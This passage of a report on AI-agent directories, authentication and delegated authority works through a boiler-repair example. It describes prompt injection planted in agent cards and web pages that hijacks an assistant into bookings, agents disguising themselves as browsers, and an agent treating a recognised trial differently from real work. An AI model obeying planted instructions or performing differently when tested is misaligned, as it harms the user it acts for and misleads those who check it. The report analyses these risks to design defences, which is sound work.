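| ARD | On the operator's domain, copied by directories | Mainly the operator | Draft specification; early directory at Hugging Face |
| OAN | In signed packages, copied by authorised directories | A registrar and the root, for identity and status | Public pilot; tests of how fast entries spread |
| ATI | In approved registries, copied by directories | The registry, for identity and status | Prototype; tests of speed only |

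### Whether the results can do the job

In *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) tested something the speed trials left out: whether searching agents' descriptions finds agents that can do the task. They collected 9,759 real agents from public platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Google Cloud's marketplace, and generated 2,952 concrete tasks. For each task, they ran the 20 agents that looked most promising and had a language model mark the results out of five. An agent that scored four or more counted as able to do the task. They then compared the marks from all 66,740 runs with the choices that 13 search methods would have made from the descriptions.

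On concrete tasks, the best method had a precision of 37.5% for its top five results, so on average fewer than two of the five agents could do the task. An old keyword-matching method scored 32.4% and beat ten of the other twelve methods, most of which match on meaning. For broader requests, closer to "sort out my heating", the best score was 23.1%.

The true figures could be somewhat better. Agents outside the chosen 20 never ran, so a search that found a capable one among them probably got no credit. But Wu and colleagues generated the tasks from the agents' own descriptions, which should have made the tasks easier to match to those descriptions than a real customer's request would be.

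*SSR* (2026) introduces a set of 1,000 synthetic agent cards and 250 queries, each with a designated right answer. Such a set can test whether a search finds the intended description, even among near-duplicates, but not whether an agent can do what its description claims, because the cards don't correspond to working agents.

Wu and colleagues found that brief trial runs substantially improved the ranking. A directory could send each boiler-repair agent a few sample faults and compare the answers. This would filter out agents that can't tell a pressure fault from a gas leak, but it wouldn't show whether an engineer arrives on the agreed day. An agent that recognised the trial could also take more care with it than with a real customer's request.

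### What credentials add to a signed description

As Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress, a signature on a card doesn't make its claims true. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, respond by requiring a credential for every skill or tool that an agent advertises. The company that wrote the skill's code signs the credential for a skill, and the operator of an outside tool signs the one for that tool. Before dealing with the agent, the caller makes four checks:

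- the issuer's signature is valid
- the credential names this agent, so nobody has copied it from another
- the skill needs no permission that the agent lacks
- the credential has not expired, and nobody has revoked it

The four checks establish that an agent holds certain code and has permission to run it, but they don't measure how well the code works. Zou and colleagues' conclusion that "an agent cannot advertise capabilities it does not possess" is therefore true only if "possess" means having the code and permission to run it. Suppose a software company sells a boiler-diagnosis skill that tells every caller to buy a new boiler. If the company signs a credential and the firm installs the skill, all four checks succeed. A swindler could buy the same skill, or write one and sign for it, since endorsement by the central registry is optional. The paper is a position paper and includes no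 benchmarks.

The same mechanism would be more useful if the issuer tested ability. A gas licensing body, for example, examines engineers before it licenses them, so its credential would show that an engineer had passed, and the four checks would stop anyone from borrowing or forging it. But the licence would cover the engineer's work on the boiler, not the agent's quotes or promises.

### Sales talk and planted instructions

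When a directory ranks agents by their descriptions, publishers have a reason to write descriptions that rank well. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports that adding only praise to a tool's description changed which tool AI models picked. Disclosure reduced the effect, but most models still preferred the heavily promoted tool. Warning the agent making the choice changed the behaviour of only one of five models.

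The paper also calculates how much a provider could spend on praising its own tool before praise stopped being its best move. In a directory of two tools, that limit is 92% of the value of a fair share (half the requests) with one model and 82% with another. A few adjectives cost almost nothing, so every boiler firm would use them.

*Advertising to Agents* recommends that directories keep sales text away from the agent while it chooses, shuffle the order of results, and present abilities and limits in structured fields that the directory controls. Its experiments support each change but did not test them together in a full directory. For boiler firms, the fields might include the area served, the call-out charge and a licence number. A firm could still enter a false licence number, so the directory would have to check each number against the licensing body's list.

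A description can also contain instructions aimed at the assistant's model. The assistant reads the card to decide whether to contact the agent, so a planted instruction can take effect before the two exchange any messages. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe ten types of manipulation, which variously steer the choice of agent, misstate its abilities or evade automated checks.

The researchers then used language models to screen cards. The best model caught 97.0% of the manipulations they inserted into real cards, and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On a separate set of synthetic cards, nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3%, so a directory's protection depends heavily on which model it uses.

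Even the best screener would reject some honest firms. If 100 cards in a directory of 10,000 were malicious, it would catch 97 of them but also flag about 168 of the 9,900 honest ones. Nearly two-thirds of the rejected firms would have done nothing wrong, and someone would have to review their complaints.

### How long a cancelled agent stays in the results

Directories and assistants keep copies of records to save time, and these copies don't change when a registry cancels an agent. The longest an assistant can keep using an outdated record is the time between the directory's refreshes plus the cache lifetime, which is how long the assistant may keep an answer before asking again.

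Take a directory that refreshes once a day and an assistant that keeps answers for an hour, the lifetime in Raskar and colleagues' example record:

1. At 02:00 on Monday, the directory copies the registry's records.
2. At 02:01, the registry cancels the boiler firm's agent.
3. At 01:59 on Tuesday, the assistant searches, finds the agent and stores the answer for an hour.
4. At 02:00, the directory refreshes and drops the agent.
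5. At 02:59, the assistant's copy expires.

The agent has remained usable for almost 25 hours after its cancellation. If a second directory copied the first one once a day, the maximum delay would rise to 49 hours. Refreshing a single directory every hour would cut the maximum to two hours, and refreshing it every five minutes would cut it to 65 minutes, most of which would come from the assistant's own cache.

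Frequent refreshes are practical. Re-reading a million records every five minutes takes about 3,300 reads a second, and a registry could reduce that by sending only the changes. But a directory still has to choose a short interval, and Zhang and colleagues don't specify one for ATI's directories, saying only that they synchronise "periodically".

NANDA aims for revocation in under a second, partly by using credentials that last less than five minutes. Short lifetimes alone aren't enough, because an assistant could keep accepting a revoked credential until it expired. The assistant would have to check the credential's status with the issuer at every contact, and the issuer's list would have to be current. The addresses in AgentFacts add another delay, because an assistant may store the most stable ones for up to six hours.

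A sensible compromise is to search stored records and check the agent's status again just before booking. The delay in detecting a cancellation then depends only on the source of the status. With GoDaddy's one-hour status tokens, a cancelled agent could still pass the check for up to an hour. That is probably tolerable if the boiler firm has closed down, but much less tolerable if someone has stolen the agent's key and is collecting deposits.

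## Authenticating an agent when it makes contact

Once the resident's assistant has chosen the boiler firm, confirmed that its registration is still active and opened a connection, each side has to verify the other's identity. This is easier for the assistant, because the firm's server presents a web certificate for bookings.example.com, and the assistant can compare that domain with the one in the registry's entry.

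The firm knows much less about the assistant. A program sends its name in a line of text called the user agent, and anyone can type "ChatGPT-User" there. Network addresses are a poor substitute, because cloud companies rent the same ones to many customers.

### A signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth is a method for software to sign the requests it sends to websites. It uses HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a 2024 standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. An IETF working group adopted it as a draft in September 2026. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it had been in live use for over a year by then.

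Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current rules. If the company that runs the assistant owns assistant.example, a request to the boiler firm would work like this:

1. The assistant's software lists the domain it is calling, the domain where its operator publishes its keys, the current time, an expiry time, an identifier for the key and a label that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth.
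2. It signs this list with the operator's private key and attaches the list and the signature to the request.
3. The firm's server downloads the operator's public keys from a fixed path on assistant.example, unless it already has a recent copy.
4. The server picks the key that matches the identifier and checks the signature, the domain and the times.
5. If everything is in order, the server records that the request came from assistant.example and decides whether to serve it.

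The method works between parties that have had no earlier contact. The server downloads the keys over HTTPS, so the result, like a web certificate, depends only on control of a domain name.

The server has to store each key with the domain it came from. Otherwise an attacker could get the server to store a key from the attacker's own site, then sign a request with that key while naming assistant.example as the sender. The server would find the key, verify the signature and attribute the request to the wrong company.

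### Copied requests and stolen keys

Someone who copies a signed request can send it again, which is called a replay. TLS encrypts requests in transit, so a copy would more likely leak from the firm's logs or from a server that handles its traffic. The copy wouldn't work at another firm, because the signed list names bookings.example.com.

The minimum signature covers neither the page address nor the body of the request, so a thief could attach it to a different message and turn a question about prices into a booking. The assistant can prevent this by also signing the page address and a hash of the body. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, but an agent that books or pays should always sign both.

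The thief could still resend the identical booking before the expiry time and bring out a second engineer. The draft recommends an expiry of 24 hours at most. Cloudflare suggests about a minute because, as Rijo notes, it doesn't check for repeated requests.

To block repeats entirely, the assistant can sign a random one-time value, called a nonce, and the server can reject any value it has already received. The server has to store each value until the signature expires. At 1,000 signed requests a second, it would store 86.4 million values if signatures last a day, or 60,000 if they last a minute. A service that runs on several machines also has to share the record among them, or a thief could send a copied request to a machine that hasn't received it before. The draft lets each service decide whether to use nonces.

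A stolen private key does more damage than a copied signature because the thief can sign new requests, and Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke the key. The operator can delete the key from its published list, but other servers may keep using their stored copies, for up to 24 hours in the draft's example. Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster remedy, but these help only against copied signatures.

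Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, told the IETF's HTTP group that the method might not be secure enough for this use. Patton and Jonathan Hoyland proposed tying each signature to one encrypted connection, so that a copied signature would fail on any other connection. The September 2026 draft omits this and leaves TLS unchanged, which makes the draft easier to adopt and lets a signature pass through intermediate servers.

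### Three alternatives

In ordinary TLS, only the website presents a certificate. In *mutual TLS*, the caller also presents one and signs data from that connection, so a copied signature is useless on any other connection. The firm must trust whichever authority issued the caller's certificate, which is again easier to arrange between business partners than between strangers.

Mutual TLS also authenticates an agent only to the first server that decrypts the traffic. Many websites pay a company such as Cloudflare to receive and filter their traffic, and a site behind such a service has to rely on it to identify the agent correctly.

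*Workload identity* is designed for software in data centres. A workload is a running piece of software, and the platform that starts it gives it a credential. WIMSE, an IETF working group, is standardising how workloads use these credentials across different systems. One of its drafts, Salowey and Sheffer's *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (2026), has workloads sign their requests, so that the signature still protects a request when servers along the way decrypt the traffic.

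*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an OpenID Foundation paper, contrasts workload identity with Web Bot Auth. Workload identity gives an agent access to a particular service where it has permissions, often as part of a process in which a user delegates authority, while Web Bot Auth can identify an agent to any website. The boiler firm's agent might therefore use workload identity with its parts supplier and Web Bot Auth with everyone else.

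With a *decentralized identifier*, the two sides can use challenge and response:

1. The assistant gives the firm its identifier.
2. The firm sends back a new random number.
3. The assistant signs the number together with the firm's name.
4. The firm looks up the public key listed for that identifier and checks the signature.

A recorded answer can't be reused, because the next number will be different. Including the firm's name in the signed answer stops an impostor from forwarding the challenge to the real assistant and passing off the answer as its own. The exchange requires an extra round trip and proves only that the caller holds the key. AgentDID, a research design that *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes briefly, adds verifiable credentials to address that limitation.

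None of these methods automatically identifies a particular running copy of an agent. Park and Siddique insist that protocols must distinguish the operator, the service, the running copy and the credential holder. The IETF has not yet settled the terms. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that two IETF working groups discussed in November how loosely existing standards distinguish software from a running copy of it.

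The table compares the methods, along with remote attestation, which measures the software itself.

| Method | The operator | The software | The particular copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Controls the domain that publishes the key | Nothing | Nothing, if copies share a key |
| Mutual TLS | Whatever the certificate's issuer checked | At most a name or version label | Only if each copy has its own certificate |
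| Workload identity | Which platform or organisation issued the credential | Which service the platform says it started | Only if the platform issues one credential per copy |
| Decentralized identifier | Holds the key; more only with a trusted credential | Nothing without such a credential | Only if each copy has its own key |
| Remote attestation | Nothing by itself | Which code and settings the hardware measured | The state of one machine when measured |

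Even the entries about the operator may not show which company's agent is making contact. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run agents, signs browser traffic with its own key, and Rijo reports that separate keys for each customer are still only planned. If one customer's agent made fake bookings, the boiler firm couldn't use the signature to tell that customer from the rest.

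### What a valid signature leaves open

Meunier and Major write that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorized the request. An operator with a bad reputation can also drop its domain and start again with another. The protocol is meant for honest operators who want others to recognize them.

A signature also can't show which model is running, or whether one is running at all. *Proof-of-Agentness* points out that a simple script can use an authenticated agent identity just as well. The boiler firm may not care, as long as the bookings are genuine. The difference matters more if the firm agreed to deal with an assistant because of the safety testing done on a particular model.

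Hijacking is the more serious gap. A web page, like an agent card, can contain planted instructions that the model follows. Staufer, Feng and colleagues note in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that security researchers found several weaknesses of this kind in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, in 2025. If a page tricks the resident's assistant into booking ten engineers, all ten requests pass every check because the assistant signs them with its genuine key.

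The sender can add a statement of purpose to the signed part of a request, such as "booking a repair for a customer". The statement may be false even though it is signed. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the identity systems now being built will let a site identify a caller but not decide whether to admit it. The resident's good intentions would not help much either, since a hijacked assistant no longer acts on them.

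### Remote attestation and its cost

Remote attestation is a way to check which software an agent is running. As the software starts, a protected chip or processor hashes the code and settings and signs the result with a key that the hardware's manufacturer has certified. A verifier compares this evidence with a list of acceptable values and reports the outcome. If someone has altered the hashed code, the values won't match. The boiler firm, as the relying party, then decides whether to deal with the agent.

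The operator needs suitable hardware, and someone has to approve the correct hash for every version. An agent with five components that each change weekly would need 260 approved values a year. A verifier that fell a few days behind would reject legitimate agents that had just installed a security fix. The operator may also have to show its code and settings to an outside reviewer, because a matching hash is of little use unless someone trustworthy has examined what it represents.

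Attestation covers only the machine that takes the measurement. The boiler firm's booking software probably sends its questions to a model on an AI company's servers, so the firm could attest its own software and still prove nothing about the model. The AI company would have to attest the model separately.

Attestation does little against hijacking either. A malicious page changes the text the model reads, but the code, the settings and the model stay the same, so the hashes still match. Park and Siddique treat attestation as additional evidence that can't replace authentication or authorization. Attestation seems worth the expense for an agent that moves large sums or handles medical records. For a boiler repair, a limit on the deposit would be cheaper and probably more useful.

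### How many agents identify themselves

At the end of 2025 very few agents offered proof of identity. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used ones and found:

- one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests
- seven published stable user-agent names and network addresses that a website could check
- six used browser-like names and home or local network addresses, and so resembled ordinary visitors
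- 21 had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were AI

These groups overlap, and the researchers relied on public documents and companies' replies without testing what the agents did.

Several large companies have since started signing requests. Google calls its signing experimental, signs only some requests and advises websites to keep checking network addresses first, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). The article cites Jérôme Segura of DataDome, who observed that Meta began signing some requests from Muse, its personal agent, around 12 October 2026. Segura still saw relatively few signed requests by the end of the month. Meta hadn't announced the change.

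DataDome says 80% of agents don't properly identify themselves. The Index implies a similar share, since 23 of its 30 agents published no stable names and addresses. But DataDome sells bot detection, so a high figure helps its business.

Cloudflare has an even larger stake. It proposed Web Bot Auth, checks signatures for its customers and sells tools for controlling agents. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Cloudflare also promotes a market in which AI companies pay for content. Websites would need to identify visitors in order to bill them.

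An independent measurement suggests that an agent would often do better to pose as a browser than to give its real name without proof. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, visited the 10,000 most popular websites as an ordinary Chrome browser and again under the name ChatGPT-User, with everything else the same. Under the AI name, 74% of sites returned the same page, 5% returned a different page and 21% refused the visit. Only 5.7% of sites refused a visit under an unknown bot's name.

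Websites served more pages when they could verify the agent's identity. The researchers also retrieved pages through Anthropic's real fetcher, which uses a network address that Anthropic publishes. It received 77% of the pages that websites had refused to send to the researchers' imitation of it. Anthropic is well known, however, and websites might still refuse a small company that signs its requests, because they can confirm the signature without knowing who the company is. Cloudflare, for instance, counts traffic as verified only after the operator has registered its keys.

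### Agents that look like their owners

Some agents work inside the owner's own browser, where the owner is already logged in. If the resident has an account with a plumbing marketplace, the assistant can open the site and click "book". The site receives the usual login from the usual device and home network. According to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), Comet appeared in website logs as Chrome. TollBit wants rules that force automated visitors to identify themselves, and it has a commercial interest in them.

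Companies disagree about whether such an agent should have to declare itself. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works "just like a human assistant". Staufer and colleagues record that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Web Bot Auth can't resolve this disagreement, because signing is voluntary. Meunier and Major stress that an unsigned request doesn't show whether it came from a person, a program or somebody trying to hide.

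Websites can look for other clues. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reports that 89% of requests from Browser Use, an open-source agent, broke a rule that real browsers follow, but that another agent, Skyvern, looked almost like a real browser.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven agents and 56 students use a test website to book flights, shop and post on a forum. Cloudflare's detection caught one of the agents, while a classifier trained on typing, scrolling and mouse movements caught all seven. For example, some agents pasted whole passages instead of typing them, or jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page.

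The classifier had trained on those same seven agents, so its success doesn't show that it would catch an unfamiliar one. Developers can also make agents move and type more like people. Mistakes could harm people who use a password manager or a screen reader, since they may also paste text and skip the mouse. Even a perfect detector wouldn't show the marketplace whether the resident had asked for the booking.

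Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, therefore advises them not to depend on detection. A valid login shows control of an account, not that a person is clicking. When an agent does declare itself, the service should check who runs it and what its owner has allowed. Whether or not it does, the service should put limits on any action with serious consequences:

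- a cap on spending
- a fresh request for the person's confirmation
- a receipt
- a way to undo the action

For the boiler repair, the marketplace could accept one booking per household without further checks, send a message to the resident's phone before taking a large deposit, and allow free cancellation for an hour. If a hijacked assistant tried to book ten engineers, it would get only one. The same measures would work against a thief with a stolen password, so the marketplace could justify them even if few agents ever used it.

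Confirmation is the weakest of the four safeguards. An assistant that can read the resident's messages can also read a texted confirmation code and enter it. The request has to reach the resident through something the assistant can't operate, such as a fingerprint check on the phone. Requests also have to be rare, or the resident will approve them all without reading them.

Loosemore regards early payment schemes as evidence that signed instructions, restricted means of payment and proper records can work together, but doesn't yet know whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing, where actions are much harder to undo. A marketplace can refund a deposit within minutes, but a tenant whose agent gives up a flat by mistake may find that someone else has already moved in.

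## Proving what an agent has been authorised to do

Suppose the boiler firm's server has verified from the assistant's signature that a request for a 240-euro visit on Thursday came from assistant.example. The firm still can't tell whether the resident asked for a repair at all, set a limit of 100 euros, or changed their mind an hour ago. As Flanagan points out, knowing which software is making a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. A service can also sometimes confirm a permission without learning whose it is, as a cinema accepts a ticket without asking who bought it.

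An ordinary login does little to prove what an agent has been authorised to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor whose agent signs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's own credentials. The portal sends every record, including a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can only read text. It writes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the login had included the agent's limits, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

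The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes this kind of login as impersonation, because the service's records show only the doctor. It recommends tokens that name both the person who gave the authority and the agent that uses it.

### Three tokens

South and colleagues build their design on OpenID Connect, which lets people sign in to one site with an account from another company, such as Google. That company, the OpenID provider, checks the login and vouches for the person. The design uses three signed records:

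- The **user's ID token** identifies the resident. The provider signs it, as it does for everyday logins.
- The **agent-ID token** identifies the assistant and can list its abilities and known limitations.
- The **delegation token** is the new part. The resident signs it to state what the assistant may do, when the permission ends and where others can check whether it still holds.

The delegation token can contain hashes of the other two, which prevents anyone from attaching it to a different person or agent. For the boiler repair, the process would run like this:

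1. The resident logs in to the provider and registers the assistant there. The company that supplies the assistant could do the registration automatically.
2. The resident signs a delegation token for a boiler repair, up to 300 euros, until Friday.
3. The assistant presents the tokens to the firm's agent.
4. The firm's agent verifies them and compares the request with the limits.

The firm can now refuse a 350-euro booking without relying on the assistant's good behaviour. But it has to trust the resident's provider, and South and colleagues concede that the provider could track which services the assistant visits. Verifiable credentials would reduce the tracking, but they lack OAuth's well-tested methods for renewing and cancelling permissions. A state can also vouch for the parties. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) describes Estonia's plan to extend its existing system of mandates to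 agents.

A limit that the firm can see also has legal value. Under the American doctrine of apparent authority, an agent's act may bind the principal if a reasonable outsider would think the agent had permission. If the resident mentions the 300-euro limit only to the assistant, a firm that accepts a 400-euro job in good faith might have a claim against the resident. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how courts will apply such doctrines to AI agents, but a signed limit would leave much less to dispute.

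However, a firm that reads "up to 300 euros" also learns how much the resident is willing to pay, and may quote 295. Cryptographic methods can prove that a price is within a limit without revealing the limit. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes such methods as promising but hard to fit into existing standards. A simpler solution is for the assistant to get a quote before showing any permission.

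### Turning an instruction into a limit

The resident won't write a token by hand. They will type something like "Get the boiler fixed this week, spend no more than 300 euros, and stay out of my work email." A model may misread the sentence, or planted text may override it, so South and colleagues consider plain language too unreliable to enforce a permission by itself. They propose that a model turn the sentence into structured rules, which the resident reviews and ordinary software then enforces. The rules might be:

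- book one boiler repair
- spend no more than 300 euros in total
- stop at the end of Friday
- read the home calendar
- never open work email

South and colleagues recommend relying mainly on rules about resources, such as accounts, files and money, because software can list these and block access to them but can't easily check whether an agent is carrying out a task sensibly. If a rule blocks access to the resident's work email, the mail service will refuse a request for it even if a web page tricks the assistant into making one.

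The translation then becomes a weak point. If the model writes "300 euros per payment" instead of "300 euros in total", two payments of 290 euros would pass. The resident might well approve the rules without noticing the mistake. South and colleagues acknowledge that people miss such errors, especially in long policies, and that an attacker could target the translation. They leave measuring the translation's reliability to future work. Five short rules for a boiler are easy to review, but a company that deploys an agent across hundreds of databases would need automatic tests as well.

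### What the OAuth group has done since

Proposals to extend OAuth to agents that cross organisational boundaries or hand work to each other have multiplied since *Identity Management for Agentic AI* came out in October 2025. Brennenstuhl's letsauth project tracks 41 specifications related to agent authorisation. Flanagan (2026) notes in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that two independent proposals share the name AAuth. One is now an input to OpenID Foundation work, and the other would extend OAuth.

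Parecki and Smith's *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (2026), a draft adopted by the IETF's OAuth working group, lets a login service identify an application it hasn't seen before. The application gives a web address as its identifier, and the service reads a description of the application there, so the two don't have to register with each other beforehand. This solves part of the boiler firm's problem, but the description doesn't show what the resident allowed.

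The group has also discussed stolen tokens. Many OAuth tokens work for anyone who holds them, as Flanagan (2026) explains in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*. In September 2026, the group examined a proposal that would tie each token to a key and require the holder to sign requests, using the same signing standard as Web Bot Auth. OAuth already has another way to tie tokens to keys. Flanagan also cautions that discussing a proposal doesn't mean accepting it.

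Work on recording what a person has allowed an agent to do seems less advanced. *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, a 2025 proposal to name the specific agent when a user gives consent, has expired. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one consistent way to record across organisations which agent is acting for which user. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes an equivalent for OpenID Connect. *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), whose authors include staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, covers only agents acting for themselves, not those acting for a user.

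The draft closest to the boiler repair is *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). OAuth has a field called `act` that can list every agent in a chain, but Liu and colleagues point out that it doesn't record the limits each agent set. The login server also fills in the field without confirmation from the delegating agent. They propose adding an ordered record of each handover and its limits. Like most of these proposals, theirs is an individual submission, which the IETF has not endorsed.

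### A chain in which authority can only shrink

The resident's permission may pass through several agents before anyone orders a part. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, warns that the user's identity tends to disappear after two handovers, so that the last system can't tell whose authority it is acting on. One solution is to keep every handover in a signed chain:

1. The resident allows the assistant to spend up to 300 euros on a boiler repair until Friday.
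2. The assistant allows the firm's repair agent to charge up to 250 euros for one visit, including parts, until Friday.
3. The repair agent allows a supplier's agent to charge up to 90 euros of that for one pump, until Thursday.

Each link may remove actions, lower the amount or bring the deadline forward, but never the reverse. The last agent's spending limit is therefore the smallest in the chain, min(300, 250, 90) = 90 euros.

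Each link also contains the public key of the agent receiving authority, and that agent signs the next link with the matching private key. Before the resident's payment service releases money, it checks every signature and confirms that no link grants more authority than the one before. The repair agent can't discard the second link and claim the full 300 euros, because using the first link alone requires the assistant's private key, which the repair agent doesn't have.

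Suppose the supplier charges 85 euros for the pump on Wednesday. The table shows what should happen to other requests.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier charges for a second pump | Fails | Its permission covers one |
| The firm charges 165 euros on Thursday | Succeeds | 85 + 165 = 250 |
| The firm charges 200 euros on Thursday | Fails | The total of 285 is under the resident's limit but over the firm's |
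| The firm charges 165 euros on Saturday | Fails | The permission ended on Friday |
| The firm charges for a second visit | Fails | Its permission covers one |
| The repair agent lets a supplier charge 260 euros | Fails | It can't pass on more than it received |
| The assistant also gives another firm 250 euros | Must fail, but the signatures are valid | The two grants add up to 500 euros |

Signed chains alone don't reveal the problem with the last request. Each grant is narrower than the resident's permission, so both chains look correct when checked separately. Somebody has to keep a running total across both chains to catch it.

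*Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes two ways to narrow a token's permissions. In OAuth token exchange, an agent requests a more limited token from a central server. The server could count the narrower tokens, but every handover has to wait for its response. Macaroons and Biscuits are token formats that let an agent add restrictions without contacting the issuer. This suits agents from different organisations, but the issuer has no record of how many narrower copies exist.

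The running total also has to stay accurate when requests arrive at the same time. If two firms each ask for 200 euros and the payment service checks both requests against the 300-euro limit before subtracting either, the resident pays 400. The design in *Provable Authority* (2026) avoids this by reserving the amount before issuing a single-use credential.

Zou and colleagues propose writing the narrowing rule into agents' signed credentials, so that a later mistake in a company's settings couldn't widen an agent's authority. The design has not been deployed. Software can easily check that 90 is less than 250, but checking whether "replace the pump and flush the system" falls within "boiler repair" is harder. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent send back its own structured interpretation of the permission for the first agent or the user to approve. For anything that costs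 money, approval should probably come from the user or a fixed rule, since two models can misunderstand the permission in the same way.

### When the resident cancels halfway

Suppose the resident cancels the permission on Wednesday evening, after the supplier has charged for the pump but before the engineer's visit. The cancellation should block the 165 euros still available to the firm and the 50 euros the assistant never passed on. It doesn't recover the 85 euros charged for the pump, because cancelling a permission doesn't undo a sale. Whether the supplier takes the pump back depends on its terms and the law.

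If a central server issued all the tokens, it can immediately stop issuing new ones, and services that check tokens with it will reject the old ones. When agents have narrowed the tokens themselves, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* finds no clear way to pass the cancellation down the chain and calls the problem largely unsolved. The supplier's agent, for example, may have no record of the resident. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets services send each other security notices almost immediately, but it helps only if every service in the chain uses it.

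In this example, the payment service is the best place to cancel, because every charge has to pass through it. The resident should also be able to reach the service without going through the assistant, because the assistant's behaviour may be the reason for cancelling.

The assistant can limit the damage in advance by granting less permission at a time. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends limiting how often an agent can use a credential, so that losses stay small even if a cancellation arrives late. The assistant could also release 90 euros for the pump and the other 160 only when the engineer arrives. After Wednesday's cancellation, the firm would have no permission to charge for the visit, even if it had not yet heard about the cancellation.

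### Signed payment mandates

Signed permissions have developed furthest commercially in payments. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes two kinds of permission, called mandates, in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). The resident first signs an intent mandate, such as "repair my boiler by Friday for up to 300 euros". When the assistant has found a firm, the resident signs a cart mandate for the exact purchase, such as a visit from this firm on Thursday at 10:00 for 240 euros. If the resident approved the purchase in advance, the assistant can create the cart mandate itself, provided the purchase meets the conditions exactly.

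According to *Provable Authority*, a mandate contains a hash of the transaction's contents, so if a firm raises the price to 280 euros after the resident has signed, the mandate no longer matches the transaction. The hash alone doesn't stop someone from submitting the same mandate twice. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds a single-use rule to AP2, and protection against mandates being used in the wrong context when many requests run at once.

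Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol instead authenticates agents to merchants. A merchant could use it to recognise the assistant and a mandate to check what the resident approved. Neither removes the difficulty of paying a firm for the first time, with no account on either side. The KYAPay protocol puts verified identity details and payment information into one token, so an agent can sign up with a new service and pay it in a single step.

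Use still appears to be small. In August 2026, Loosemore wrote that agents were beginning to pay autonomously, "albeit at the margins", while payment networks invested heavily. Loosemore also reported fast growth in shopping traffic from AI services, but much of that may be people who follow a chatbot's link and then make the purchase themselves, so it is weak evidence that customers are ready to let an agent spend money unsupervised.

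### Permission does not reveal intent

Reyzelman objects that identity systems show who is calling but not whether to let the caller in. The same objection applies to permissions. Suppose a swindler's agent card contains hidden instructions, and the assistant's model follows them and books the swindler for a "boiler repair" on Thursday at 290 euros. The resident's signature is genuine, the price is under the limit and the date is before Friday. Every check succeeds, and the payment mandate accurately records that the resident authorized a purchase of this kind.

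No token can show whether the model chose the firm for a good reason. A delegation token can include a summary of the agent's goal, which would help a service notice that a request for a new television doesn't fit. It wouldn't help the service detect the swindler, whose request matches the goal. Permissions are still useful because they limit what a manipulated agent can do, but the resident should set them assuming the agent may one day use them all.

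The most effective limit here would be a narrower permission from the resident, allowing bookings only with firms that hold a current gas licence. The payment service could check the licence with the licensing body. That would stop an unlicensed swindler even if the model had been deceived. But it might also rule out an honest firm whose licence the system couldn't confirm, leaving the resident without heating for another night. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recognises this conflict: agents are useful because they can handle the unexpected, but nobody can list in advance the exact permissions they will need.

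Asking the resident for fresh confirmation can cover the unexpected cases. In the standard method, CIBA, the agent asks the login service for approval, the service sends a request to the resident's phone, and the agent continues other work until the answer arrives. The agent can write the description shown on the phone, so a hijacked agent could call a swindler "your usual repair firm". The payment service should therefore add the payee and amount from the transaction itself.

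Confirmation doesn't scale well. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* predicts that one person will have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day, and *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the standards, concludes that CIBA can't keep up with that volume. The usual solution is to ask only about unusual or risky actions, but a system that flagged 1% of 2,000 daily decisions would still send 20 requests a day. A request to approve a 290-euro payment to an unknown firm is reasonable, but not if the person has already received 19 other requests that day.

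Spending limits need no attention from the resident once they are set. Loosemore recommends that the payment service add a cap of its own. If it capped the first payment to any new firm at 100 euros, the swindler would get 100 euros instead of 290.

A cap on spending doesn't protect information. To arrange the visit, the assistant reads the resident's calendar and tells a stranger when someone will be at home. A hijacked assistant could use the same two permissions to tell a burglar when the house will be empty. The resident can reduce that risk by giving the assistant three possible appointment times instead of access to the calendar.

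## Scheduling work among agents of different owners

The resident's assistant can now find boiler firms, check who they are and prove that it may spend up to 300 euros. It still has to get an engineer, a pump and the resident into the same house at the same time. Scheduling means deciding which agent does which task, when, and with what resources. It involves four jobs, which different parties would do.

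| Job | In the boiler repair | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
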